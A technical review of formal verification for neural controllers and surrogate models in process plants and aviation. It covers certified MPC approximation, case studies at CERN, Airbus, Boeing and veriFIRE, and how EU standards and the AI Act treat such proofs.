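Published guarantees for neural controllers of chemical processes seem to be rare. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) gives one for a simulated stirred-tank reactor with four states. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which uses a plant model to plan several steps ahead and solves an optimisation problem each time it acts. The network needs much less computation than this controller once it is running.

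They do not use a verifier. Instead, they design the original controller with enough margin to tolerate the network's mistakes, as follows:

1. They choose ε, the largest permitted difference between the network's action and the original controller's.
2. They calculate how far such a difference can move the plant in one step, and add a bound on noise and model error. This total is the *d* in the earlier formula for accumulated error.
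3. They design the original controller to keep its planned states inside the safety limits by at least the accumulated error.
4. They train the network on enough examples to keep its difference from the original controller below ε.

For the last step, every state the plant might visit needs a training example within a distance of

(ε − ε_D) / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

where ε_D is the largest error on the training examples, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network. Suppose ε − ε_D is 0.1 and the two constants add up to 10. Each example then covers a distance of 0.01 in every direction. If the four states each run from −1 to 1, covering them all takes 100⁴, or 100 million, examples, and each one requires solving the planning problem once. A fifth state would multiply that number by 100.

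Even a certified guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold. Engineers may have to estimate the original controller's Lipschitz constant from samples, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the guarantee. The original controller can also change its behaviour abruptly where a different constraint takes effect, so the nearest example may lie on the other side of such a change. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense data alone cannot rule this out. The margin in step 3 may also grow with the planning horizon until no permitted plan remains.

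### Delays, coupled loops and uncertain models

Plants often respond late, because material takes time to flow through a pipe or an analyser takes time to report. Suppose the tank's controller receives each measurement three steps late, so that *u*(*t*) = −*x*(*t* − 3). A deviation that has been steady at 1 then swings to −1.25 and back to 1.5, and the swings keep growing, even though the same network halved the deviation without the delay. To model the delay, a tool has to include the last three measurements as extra states, which turns a one-state problem into a four-state one.

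Loops also affect each other. Suppose two tanks each halve their own deviation at every step, but each also receives 0.6 of the other's:

*x*₁(*t*+1) = 0.5*x*₁(*t*) + 0.6*x*₂(*t*)

*x*₂(*t*+1) = 0.6*x*₁(*t*) + 0.5*x*₂(*t*)

Each loop is stable alone, but if both deviations start at 1, they grow by 10% at every step. Separate certificates for the two controllers would not reveal this instability. Analysing the loops together adds states, and large equipment can have many. A distillation column model that tracks one composition on each of 40 trays has at least 40 states, far too many for a tool to split the starting set into boxes. Reachable sets are also harder to compute for slow processes, because a plant that takes a day to settle may need over a thousand control steps. Lyapunov and barrier proofs avoid the long horizon but still have to handle the large number of states.

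All of these proofs concern the plant model, and the real plant will differ from it. In the tank's equation, the factor 0.5 describes how strongly the temperature responds to heat. If the true factor is *b*, the controller multiplies the deviation by 1 − *b* at each step. For any *b* between 0.3 and 0.7, the deviation shrinks by at least 30% per step. If *b* were 2.1, the deviation would grow by 10% per step and change sign each time. A verifier can treat *b* as an extra input with its own range, so that one proof covers every plant whose factor lies in that range.

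Other model errors can enter as a disturbance *w* added to the state. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition for this, in which ψ(*w*) limits how much the disturbance can add to *V*:

*V*(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*) + ψ(*w*)

If ψ(*w*) never exceeds ν, and ν/κ is at most ρ, then *V* stays at or below ρ whenever it starts there. For the tank, with *V* = |*x*|, κ = 0.5 and disturbances of up to 0.1, ν/κ is 0.2. The deviation may never reach zero, but once it is within 0.2 of zero, it stays within that range.

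The proof assumes that the model's error stays within the limit of 0.1. Engineers have to estimate this limit from plant data, usually by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, so the worst-case guarantee depends on statistical evidence about the model. They can keep checking the limit while the plant runs, which matters because the model can become less accurate as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and feeds change. Once the error exceeds the limit, the certificate no longer applies, even though the network has not changed.

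## What happened when industrial networks were verified

Most results so far come from competitions, simulations and image classifiers. A few organisations have run verifiers on networks built for their own equipment. Only one of these cases, at CERN, involves the kind of controller and computer that a process plant would use. The others come mainly from aviation, but they include tasks that plants also perform, such as predicting when a part will wear out.

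### A controller for CERN's cooling towers

The cooling towers supply cold water to the equipment around the Large Hadron Collider. Hot water sprays in at the top of each tower and air enters at the bottom. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the air rises without the fan, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray. The controller chooses the mode and fan speed to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. A model predictive controller can do this, but a PLC may lack the memory and computing power to run one, so engineers trained a neural network to imitate it. The network reads three temperatures and has four hidden layers of eight neurons, about the size of many plant networks.

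*Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* compares three tools on six questions about this network. nnenum is a network verifier, Z3 is a general-purpose SMT solver from Microsoft, and PLCverif is CERN's tool for checking PLC programs. The first two rows give average times because each covers several questions.

| Question | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network select each mode? | 4,932 s | 454 s | Under 1 s | Yes |
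| Can the fan speed fall in each of four ranges? | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | Under 1 s | Yes |
| Does the fan stay between 60% and 100% in ventilation mode? | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | Not possible | Yes |
| Does ventilation mode stay on if all temperatures rise? | 144 s | 727 s | Under 1 s | Yes |
| Is the calculation of mode probabilities free of overflow? | 11 s | Not possible | Not possible | No |
| Does the mode stay the same under small input changes? | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | Not possible | Yes |

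A counterexample is the desired result in the first two rows, because it shows that the network can select that mode or speed. In the last row, a counterexample was bound to exist, but it shows engineers where the network switches between modes. The fan-speed counterexample revealed a real fault, because the network also broke the rule when the team entered the counterexample's three temperatures into a simulator of the Siemens PLC. The absence of overflow was the only property that any tool proved.

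nnenum was by far the fastest but could answer only three of the six questions. It accepted networks with a single output, so the team had to split the network in two, which ruled out any property that involves both the mode and the fan speed. The team also had to copy the weights out of the PLC code by hand. They tried α,β-CROWN as well, but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. PLCverif handled every question and checked the code that would actually run, but some questions took it more than an hour.

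Even a short property is easy to get wrong. In the published code, ventilation is mode 0 in the fan-speed rule but mode 2 in the rising-temperature rule. The fan-speed rule also lacks a "not", so as printed it requires the fan to break its limits. These errors may be only in the paper. But if the tools checked the printed version, the rising-temperature counterexample may reflect a mistake in the rule rather than in the network.

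The team also tested the network on every possible input, of which there are only 273,921 when temperatures are rounded to one decimal place. This took 288 seconds and checked every property at once, which was faster than Z3 on any single question. For inputs rounded in this way, the test is as conclusive as a proof. But it does not scale, because a fourth temperature with 100 possible values would increase the running time to eight hours, and a fifth would increase it to about a month.

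This was a preliminary version of the network. In *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, a talk from CERN's industrial controls group, Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) stressed that CERN had not yet deployed it. None of the six questions covers whether the water stays within its temperature limits, because that depends on the towers as well as the network. The team left such closed-loop properties to future work.

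### A wildfire detector with one easy property and one hard one

veriFIRE is a joint project of Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It concerns an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. One network picks out suspicious patches and a second gives each patch a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified the second network, which has 92,481 parameters and reads two successive images of 25 by 25 pixels.

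The first property is a form of monotonicity, that making a fire stronger should not lower its score. The team took 2,011 recorded backgrounds without a fire and added an artificial fire signal to the later image. Let *b* be the background, *t* the signal and *s* its strength. For each pair, the property is

for all *s* from 1 to 2, *f*(*b* + *s* × *t*) ≥ *f*(*b* + *t*).

An extra layer in front of the network computes *b* + *s* × *t*, so the verifier handles only one input. This version is weaker than full monotonicity because it allows the score, for example, to rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and then fall back to 0.8.

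α,β-CROWN settled every case in under five minutes. It proved the property for 1,134 samples (56%) and refuted it for 877 (44%), using about 126 hours of processor time in all. A detector that can become less confident as a fire grows sounds alarming, but Refaeli and colleagues do not report how far the scores fell, or whether any fell below the alert threshold. The property has no margin, so even a negligible dip counts as a violation.

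The second property concerns blur. A young fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The amount of spread differs slightly, even between sensors of the same model. The score must stay at or above the alert threshold for every position of the fire within the pixel (two inputs), every plausible amount of blur and every intensity within the working range.

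The sensor's manufacturer supplies a mathematical model of the blur, but verifiers cannot easily handle its nonlinear operations. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained another network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate the model and placed it in front of the detector. This blur network's errors on the training and validation data were smaller than the sensor's noise. Each certificate covers the detector combined with the blur network, which they tested but did not verify. They list verifying it as future work.

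With a limit of four hours per background, α,β-CROWN proved the blur property for 548 backgrounds, refuted it for 212 and timed out on 1,251 (62%). The paper gives the number of backgrounds as 1,698 in one place and 2,011 in another, and the three outcomes add up to 2,011.

The paper gives an average time of 2,188 seconds, or about 36 minutes, but it counts every timeout as zero. The cases that α,β-CROWN solved took about 1,220 GPU-hours. If every timeout ran for its full four hours, the timeouts took another 5,000 GPU-hours, which brings the total to about 6,200 and the true average to about three hours per case. Twenty GPUs would need 13 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the bill would be about $12,000, most of it for cases that timed out without an answer. A company could afford that once for a safety-critical product, but it might have to pay again each time it retrained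 the network.

The blur property was evidently not easy to verify, even with only four inputs. The region covers the full range of all four, and a change in the 5-by-5 patch can affect 3,136 neurons in the detector's first layer alone, compared with 32 hidden neurons in the whole CERN network.

Finding a counterexample took 43.5 seconds on average, while a proof took 2.2 hours. The team had set the lowest intensity in the range at a level that the detector classified satisfactorily in conventional simulation, yet the verifier found missed fires on at least 212 backgrounds. Engineers now trace such failures to particular background textures or fire patterns and use them to choose new training data.

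The paper reports no results for a retrained detector. It describes the system as under consideration for use on aircraft but elsewhere says the networks are already deployed in an operational system, so the effect on the product is unclear. The paper also says that verification needs more work before it can become part of the standard development process.

### Remaining life and stress in aircraft parts

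Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to VNN-COMP that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. They read measurements from several sensors over a window of time, much as a plant's maintenance model might do for a pump or compressor. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- Robustness, where between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%
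- Monotonicity, where readings shift by 5% to 20% from a measured point
- If-then rules, where the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges

α,β-CROWN solved every Collins instance in 2025. In 2026 the benchmark had 62 instances, and the scores that Ladner and colleagues report imply that no tool did better on it than α,β-CROWN. The number of inputs makes the robustness instances look harder than they are, because at most 16 inputs change at once. A plant model that reads a long history could be just as manageable if engineers ask about one or two faulty instruments at a time.

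These results measure the verifiers more than the networks. A script generated the robustness and monotonicity properties around random test points, and Collins offered the networks as a realistic example for future aircraft. Neither competition report mentions any change to the networks because of these results.

Airbus tested a surrogate that predicts stresses in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it. The full simulation is too slow to run for every flight of every aircraft, so maintenance schedules rely on cautious assumptions about the whole fleet. A fast surrogate could allow a separate schedule for each aircraft. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs, or about 77,000 parameters.

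The requirement was that when each load changed by up to 5% of its own value, a predicted stress of 10 or less in scaled units would change by at most 1, and a larger stress by at most 5%. The team checked this at 1,000 test points. They first ran an attack to find counterexamples, then tried to prove the remaining points with CROWN, and used a mixed-integer solver on those still unresolved. The table compares two versions of the network, one trained for 2 passes through the data and one for 500.

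| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the mixed-integer solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 17 s | 320 s |
| Time for the solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Verification on an ordinary desktop processor gave a definite answer at every point, even though all 216 inputs could vary. The attack found every counterexample, so the formal methods revealed no new faults, but they proved that there were no violations at the other points. Airbus had previously sampled random inputs around each point, which took a lot of computing and could never prove that no violation existed.

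Some of the failures may come from the requirement rather than the network. Suppose a stress equals the difference between two loads of 100 and 80. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress rises by 45%, from 20 to 29, so even a perfect surrogate would fail the test. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into a looser requirement.

These networks were research prototypes, less mature than the ones Airbus was developing for use. The developers still learned from the analysis that longer training did not make the networks more stable and that some of the 81 outputs were much easier to attack than others. The team planned to make stability part of the training objective.

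In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied Venus, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to two Boeing systems. One is an image classifier with about 100,000 neurons that identifies obstacles near an aircraft. Venus could not set up the problem efficiently until they improved how it encodes convolutional layers. They then tested 20 images, allowing each input value to change by up to 0.001. Venus proved that the classification could not change for six images, showed that it could for two, and timed out after two hours on each of the other 12.

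The other Boeing network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because another vehicle may be in the way. It has eight inputs and 256 ReLUs, so it is closer in size to a plant model. Venus completed every check on it in under a second. For 50 situations that led to a collision, the team also varied one input at a time, as if a single sensor had failed. The warning failed in three of them when the other vehicle's speed was wrong, and in one for each of the other inputs. A plant engineer could use the same check to rank the instruments that feed a soft sensor.

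Venus does not support the sigmoid in this network's last layer, so the team checked the sigmoid's input instead of its output. Because a sigmoid always rises, its output reaches the warning threshold of 0.75 exactly when its input reaches about 1.10. The same method works for any network whose only smooth function comes at the end.

### Comparing a surrogate with the equations

The Airbus requirement compares the surrogate only with itself, so a network could meet it and still predict the wrong stress. *Verification of Neural Network Surrogates* (Haddad, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates the largest possible difference between a surrogate and the equations it replaces. Most of the team worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

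Their example is a stirred-tank reactor that turns two feeds, A and B, into an intermediate and then a product. Two small ReLU networks replace the nonlinear terms in the reactor's equations. The first of these terms is

τ × *K* × *C*_A × *C*_B

where τ is the time that material spends in the reactor, *K* is a rate constant that may vary by 10%, and *C*_A and *C*_B are concentrations. Because the true formula is so short, a commercial solver, Gurobi, can search for the point where the network's error is largest.

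The team added the mass balances and the reactor's minimum conversion and yield as constraints to exclude states that the reactor could never reach. They solved the problem twice, applying the constraints first to the true reaction terms and then to the network's predictions. Both solutions are necessary because an inaccurate network may exclude points that the real reactor can reach. The larger answer is the guaranteed limit, and it was tighter than the limit for the plain box.

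The team then used the surrogates to find the shortest reaction time that meets the conversion and yield requirements. The true minimum is 337.7 seconds.

| Neurons | Error in the reaction time |
|---|---|
| 45 | −4.29% |
| 90 | −3.17% |
| 135 | +0.99% |
| 180 | +0.05% |

Haddad and colleagues consider even the less accurate networks adequate. But 337.7 seconds is the shortest time that works, so a reactor set to a time 4% shorter would miss at least one of its requirements. An engineer would need a larger network or a safety margin.

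This result is the most directly useful to process engineers because it gives a worst-case error in the quantity they care about. It is also the hardest to extend because the solver needs the true equations.

The power-flow benchmark in VNN-COMP avoids this problem by checking whether predictions satisfy physical constraints, instead of comparing them with the correct answer. Its networks predict how a power grid should meet a given demand, which normally requires solving a difficult optimisation problem. Extra layers calculate how far the prediction breaks four kinds of constraint, on power balance, line capacity, generator output and voltage. The verifier looks for the worst violation. A prediction that passes would be close to physically possible, but it could still be an expensive way to run the grid.

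α,β-CROWN's solve rate of 91.3% in 2025 is hard to interpret, because the designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violations until a simple attack no longer found counterexamples easily. The limits therefore reflect what the networks could withstand, not what a grid operator needs. Ladner and colleagues also note that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

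A chemical engineer could use the same idea with little extra work by adding a linear layer that subtracts a surrogate's predicted product flows from its feed flow. A verifier can then bound the mass-balance error over the whole operating domain without needing the simulation.

### Who did the work and what it changed

The table gathers the cases that report separate counts of proofs and counterexamples.

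| Case | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire detector, intensity | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Wildfire detector, blur | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |
| Airbus stress surrogate, 500 passes | 216 | 552 | 448 | 0 |
| Boeing image classifier, changes of 0.001 | 195,075 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boeing landing network, changes of 1 | 8 | 97 | 3 | 0 |

The Airbus surrogate was easier to verify than the blur property, although it has 54 times as many varying inputs. The surrogate is a shallow network and its loads change by only 5%, while the blur property covers the full range of conditions. The number of inputs is therefore at best a rough guide to difficulty. The networks at CERN, Boeing and Sandia are similar in size to plant models, and none seems to have been too large for a suitable tool.

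Expertise was scarcer than computing power, and none of these projects involved ordinary control engineers downloading a verifier and applying it unaided. The veriFIRE team included Guy Katz, one of the developers of Reluplex, and still took four years to get from first stating the properties in 2022 to these results. Boeing worked with the group at Imperial College London that maintains Venus. Airbus wrote its own mixed-integer verifier and its own version of CROWN. Even CERN's team, which already verified PLC programs, could not get α,β-CROWN to work.

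Counterexamples were more useful to the developers than proofs. They exposed the fan-speed fault at CERN, pointed to gaps in the wildfire detector's training data and identified the weakest outputs of the Airbus surrogate. But finding them did not always require a verifier. The attack found every counterexample in the Airbus study, and exhaustive testing would have found the fault at CERN in five minutes. An engineer who mainly wants to find faults would do better to start with an attack and then use a verifier on the points where the attack finds no counterexample.

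Networks with ordinary training often violated monotonicity. The wildfire detector had 877 such failures. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in 2026. The designers of those properties may have picked ones that were likely to fail. Even so, an engineer who needs an estimate to rise with temperature should not assume that training on plant data will ensure it.

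None of these studies reports that an organisation deployed a network because of a proof, or that a retrained network satisfied a property that the original had failed. Companies may do such work without publishing it, but the public evidence so far shows only that verification has helped developers find faults in prototypes.

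## What standards and regulators ask for

The main standards and European laws that apply to process plants do not currently appear to require formal proofs, so companies lack one possible reason to pay for them. A few standards recommend formal methods, and the other rules call for different evidence, such as test results, documentation and backup systems.

### Standards on AI and functional safety

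ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is entirely about formal methods but does not require anyone to use them. Windmann and colleagues cite it as a standard that stresses worst-case guarantees, but it does so only because of its subject. ISO/IEC describe formal methods as "complementary to other methods" and acknowledge that they can be hard to scale. ISO/IEC also say that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but that proving it requires formal analysis. Part 1 of the series surveys other techniques and the draft Part 3 covers statistical ones, so developers can follow the series without formally proving robustness.

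Fink and colleagues describe the advice as stronger, writing in their review that ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (on AI and functional safety) and ISO/PAS 8800 (on road vehicles) all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. But TR 5469 is a technical report, which informs readers and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements, but these would bind a plant only if the company adopted them or if a customer or regulator insisted.

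IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, matters more to plants. Fink and colleagues reported in 2025 that the current version does not consider neural networks for such systems. This leaves engineers without agreed criteria for counting a network as a layer of protection, though it is not quite a ban. Even with a certificate for the network, an assessor would have to decide which properties were enough, which verifiers to trust and how much margin to leave for rounding. A revision of the standard would need to settle such questions before assessors could give a proof much credit. Plants can still use networks in ordinary control.

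### The AI Act's robustness article

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed technical requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, state its accuracy in the instructions, and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples.

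The article lists redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", as a way to achieve robustness, but does not mention formal proof. A plant that returns to laboratory samples and manual control when a soft sensor fails therefore already partly addresses the robustness requirement. A stability certificate could also serve as evidence, for example that an instrument error of 1% never moves the estimate by more than the tolerance, but the developer may support that claim with tests instead.

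Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more precise, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and set the new dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, 16 months later than originally planned. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, a delay of 12 months.

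A model already on the market or in service by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Routine retraining of a soft sensor on new data changes its weights but not its architecture, so it is unclear whether this counts as a significant change.

### When an industrial model is high-risk

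An industrial model can become high-risk through either annex. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A model is high-risk under this annex if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product that one of these laws covers, or is itself such a product.
- The law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also count some products whose makers may assess them internally, provided that they follow official standards.

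Annex III lists sensitive uses. The closest to process plants is safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Commission says such infrastructure includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Much therefore depends on the definition of "safety component". The European Union's definition, adopted in July 2026, covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes a model used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or quality control, unless the model's failure would endanger health and safety.

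The table applies these rules to some typical models. The first three rows adapt examples from the Commission's draft guidelines.

| What the model does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Yes, if the equipment needs third-party assessment | Its purpose is safety |
| Monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown | Yes, on the same condition | Its purpose is safety |
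| Adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel | Yes, on the same condition, if a failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide | Its failure endangers people |
| Detects dangerous faults in a town's water supply | Probably | Annex III covers water supply |
| Estimates octane number to help a refinery blend petrol | Probably not | An error normally affects only quality and cost |

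The European Commission would classify the gas appliance's combustion model as a safety component only if the appliance's design lets a failure of the model cause harm, and a merely theoretical possibility is not enough. By the same reasoning, a plant could argue that a soft sensor in a reactor's control loop is not a safety component if a separate shutdown system would reliably stop the reactor first. The guidelines do not cover that case. They are also non-binding and predate the July amendment. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* gives the expected date of a final version as the end of 2026.

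Even a high-risk model in pressure equipment may not have to meet all of Article 15. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation could affect plants that buy compressors, mixers or packaging machines with built-in AI. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The July amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct technical requirements. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

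EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the practical effect depends on the requirements the Commission writes. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, so they seem unlikely to include formal proof. They will apply to a camera system that stops a machine when somebody comes too close, but usually not to a soft sensor that estimates product quality.

### The pharmaceutical soft sensor

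The high-risk areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act do not cover the manufacture of medicines. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The text of the Act therefore does not support Windmann and colleagues' claim that soft sensors which inform manufacturing decisions, batch release or dosing in the pharmaceutical industry will "very likely" be high-risk under Article 6 and Annex III.

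Annex I also gives the claim little support. It covers medical devices and diagnostic tests but not medicines. A wrong estimate of penicillin concentration could contribute to the release of a bad batch and harm patients, but the soft sensor would still not be a component of a product that Annex I covers. This could change if the model also protected a fermenter that counts as pressure equipment. It could also change if "dosing" meant choosing a patient's dose, as it does for the vancomycin controller, because such software may itself be a medical device.

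A company that made this mistake might prepare for obligations that do not apply to it. It would still have good reason to test the soft sensor thoroughly, because separate rules apply to medicine makers.

### Annex 22 and AI in medicine production

EU medicine makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules for producing medicines of consistent quality. In July 2025 the European authorities published a draft of Annex 22, an addition to the GMP guide on artificial intelligence. It covers models that always give the same output for the same input. Models that might give different outputs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", according to the draft text quoted on the blog of ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. The draft also excludes models that keep learning during use.

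An ordinary neural soft sensor passes this test if its weights stay fixed after training, because the same inputs then give the same estimate, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. A large language model that samples its answers would fail.

The same seems to apply to a soft sensor with randomised smoothing, because of the random noise. Fixing the random numbers would make its output repeatable, but developers would have to check that the statistical guarantee still held. Verifiers based on bounds or branch and bound avoid this problem because they analyse the network without changing how it runs.

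The draft does not require a formal proof. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) highlights the draft's requirements for explainability and confidence scores. A formal proof would not meet these, because it does not explain a particular estimate or indicate how likely it is to be right.

The final annex may allow more kinds of model than the draft. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many respondents opposed a blanket ban on particular technologies and preferred rules based on how critical the task is and what the model is for. The European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* says the agency is reassessing the exclusions. IntuitionLabs still treated the text as a consultation draft in October 2026.

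### Why aviation has more reason to pay

Companies in aviation have a stronger reason to pay for proofs, because they must convince a regulator that a design is safe before an aircraft can enter service. The established standard for ordinary airborne software, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets developers use proofs to meet some objectives they would otherwise meet by testing.

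Neural networks fit this system less easily. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain that a network's behaviour comes mainly from data rather than from instructions written by people, as in ordinary software. Their working group included experts from Airbus, Safran and Thales, and from rail and car companies. Its seven main challenges included specifying networks, verifying them and ensuring their robustness. The group considered networks for systems of every level of criticality. Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus, who later worked on verifying the company's stress surrogate, belonged to the same research project.

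In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists or works with people. Windmann and colleagues call it comprehensive, but probably too comprehensive for industrial AI that is not high-risk. Guidance does not make proof compulsory, but it gives manufacturers an idea of the evidence the authority will examine, so they can judge whether a proof would help. The July 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

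Engineers at a process plant can often make their safety case, the argument that the plant is acceptably safe, without proving anything about a neural controller, because they can base the case on a separate shutdown system. Suppose the controller pushes a reactor past its temperature limit once a year, and the shutdown system fails to act one time in 1,000. The two failures would coincide about once in 1,000 years, or about once a century if the controller exceeded the limit ten times as often. The engineers can then check whether either rate is acceptable.

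This argument holds only if the shutdown system is independent. If both systems read the same faulty thermometer, for example, they may fail together, and multiplying the two rates gives a far too optimistic result. A proof about the network would not remove that weakness. If the systems are independent, a proof might reduce unnecessary shutdowns, but the plant would still need the shutdown system.

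An aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state, and a network that warns of collisions may be one of the last defences against them. Plants come closest to this situation when there is no independent check on the model's output. If a medicine maker released batches based on a soft sensor's estimate alone, without a laboratory test, the case for a proof would be stronger, even though no regulator had asked for one.

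## Why plant engineers rarely use formal verification

Windmann and colleagues cite two earlier literature reviews to support their view that worst-case guarantees do not suit industrial AI. Neither review measured how verifiers perform on industrial models. Plant engineers still have practical reasons to avoid formal proofs, and some of those reasons are better supported than that view.

### Where the claim comes from

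Windmann and colleagues support the phrase "not broadly applicable" by citing a survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues list formal verification as one of two basic approaches for automatic systems, which work in a closed environment whose safety rules designers know in advance. The other approach is a monitor that checks outputs while the system runs. Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, work in more open environments. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues write that general use of formal verification "seems questionable" for these systems, because nobody can write down every safety rule and the number of possible situations may be too large.

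A reactor with a fixed set of instruments and known operating limits is closer to the automatic group than a car in traffic is. The survey therefore gives little support for general claims about industrial AI.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues also say that formal verification is limited to networks of moderate size and certain architectures. Their example is the 300-ReLU network from *Reluplex*, which is larger than most process networks.

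Windmann and colleagues cite the other paper, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), when explaining why they prefer realistic stress tests to formal stability guarantees. Ashmore and colleagues argue that a region around a point "does little to indicate" which real disturbances a system can tolerate. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to changes in image contrast less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather. They give no data for this argument, and say that the difficulty is greatest for problems with many dimensions. They also list formal verification alongside testing as a normal part of checking a model. Their objection applies less strongly to a soft sensor, because its inputs are already physical quantities, although small boxes around those inputs represent sensor faults poorly.

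Windmann and colleagues also write that adversarial perturbations rarely occur in practice, but give no source for this.

### What surveys of practitioners cover

No published study appears to cover process engineers' views on neural network verification. The closest is *Adopting Artificial-Intelligence Systems in Manufacturing*, by May, Cassel and colleagues, a survey of 26 people who work on AI for manufacturing, mainly in one European country. About three-quarters named data preparation as one of the most challenging phases, while ten named testing. None of the 11 questions concerned formal verification, so the answers do not show whether participants had rejected it or never heard of it.

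Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 AI practitioners and checked their findings in a survey of 50 more. Twelve of the 15 rated robustness as very or critically important, so lack of interest in it does not seem to be the explanation in that group. But the interviewees worked on tasks such as fraud detection, recommendations and video streaming, and none listed work on a process plant.

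The most detailed evidence concerns ordinary software. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove that programs meet a written specification, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Only nine of the 30 worked in industry, but 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects.

| Point raised | Interviews, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Whether verification is worthwhile depends on how critical the software is | 22 |
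| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Performance of the tools is a concern | 16 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes | 12 |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| The cost may outweigh the benefit | 10 |

The interviews were open-ended, so these counts show how often a subject came up, not how many people would have agreed if asked. More than half the interviewees also developed tools they used, which may have made them more favourable to verification than a typical engineer.

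Users of deductive tools for verifying code often have to annotate the program and guide the proof, which 12 interviewees named among the hardest parts. A network verifier runs by itself once the user supplies the network and the property, though writing the property is no easier than it is for code.

### Requirements are hard to state

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that the team building a small navigation system had difficulty finding suitable input regions, because robustness usually applies to specific images. Their proofs therefore gave no real guarantee for unseen data.

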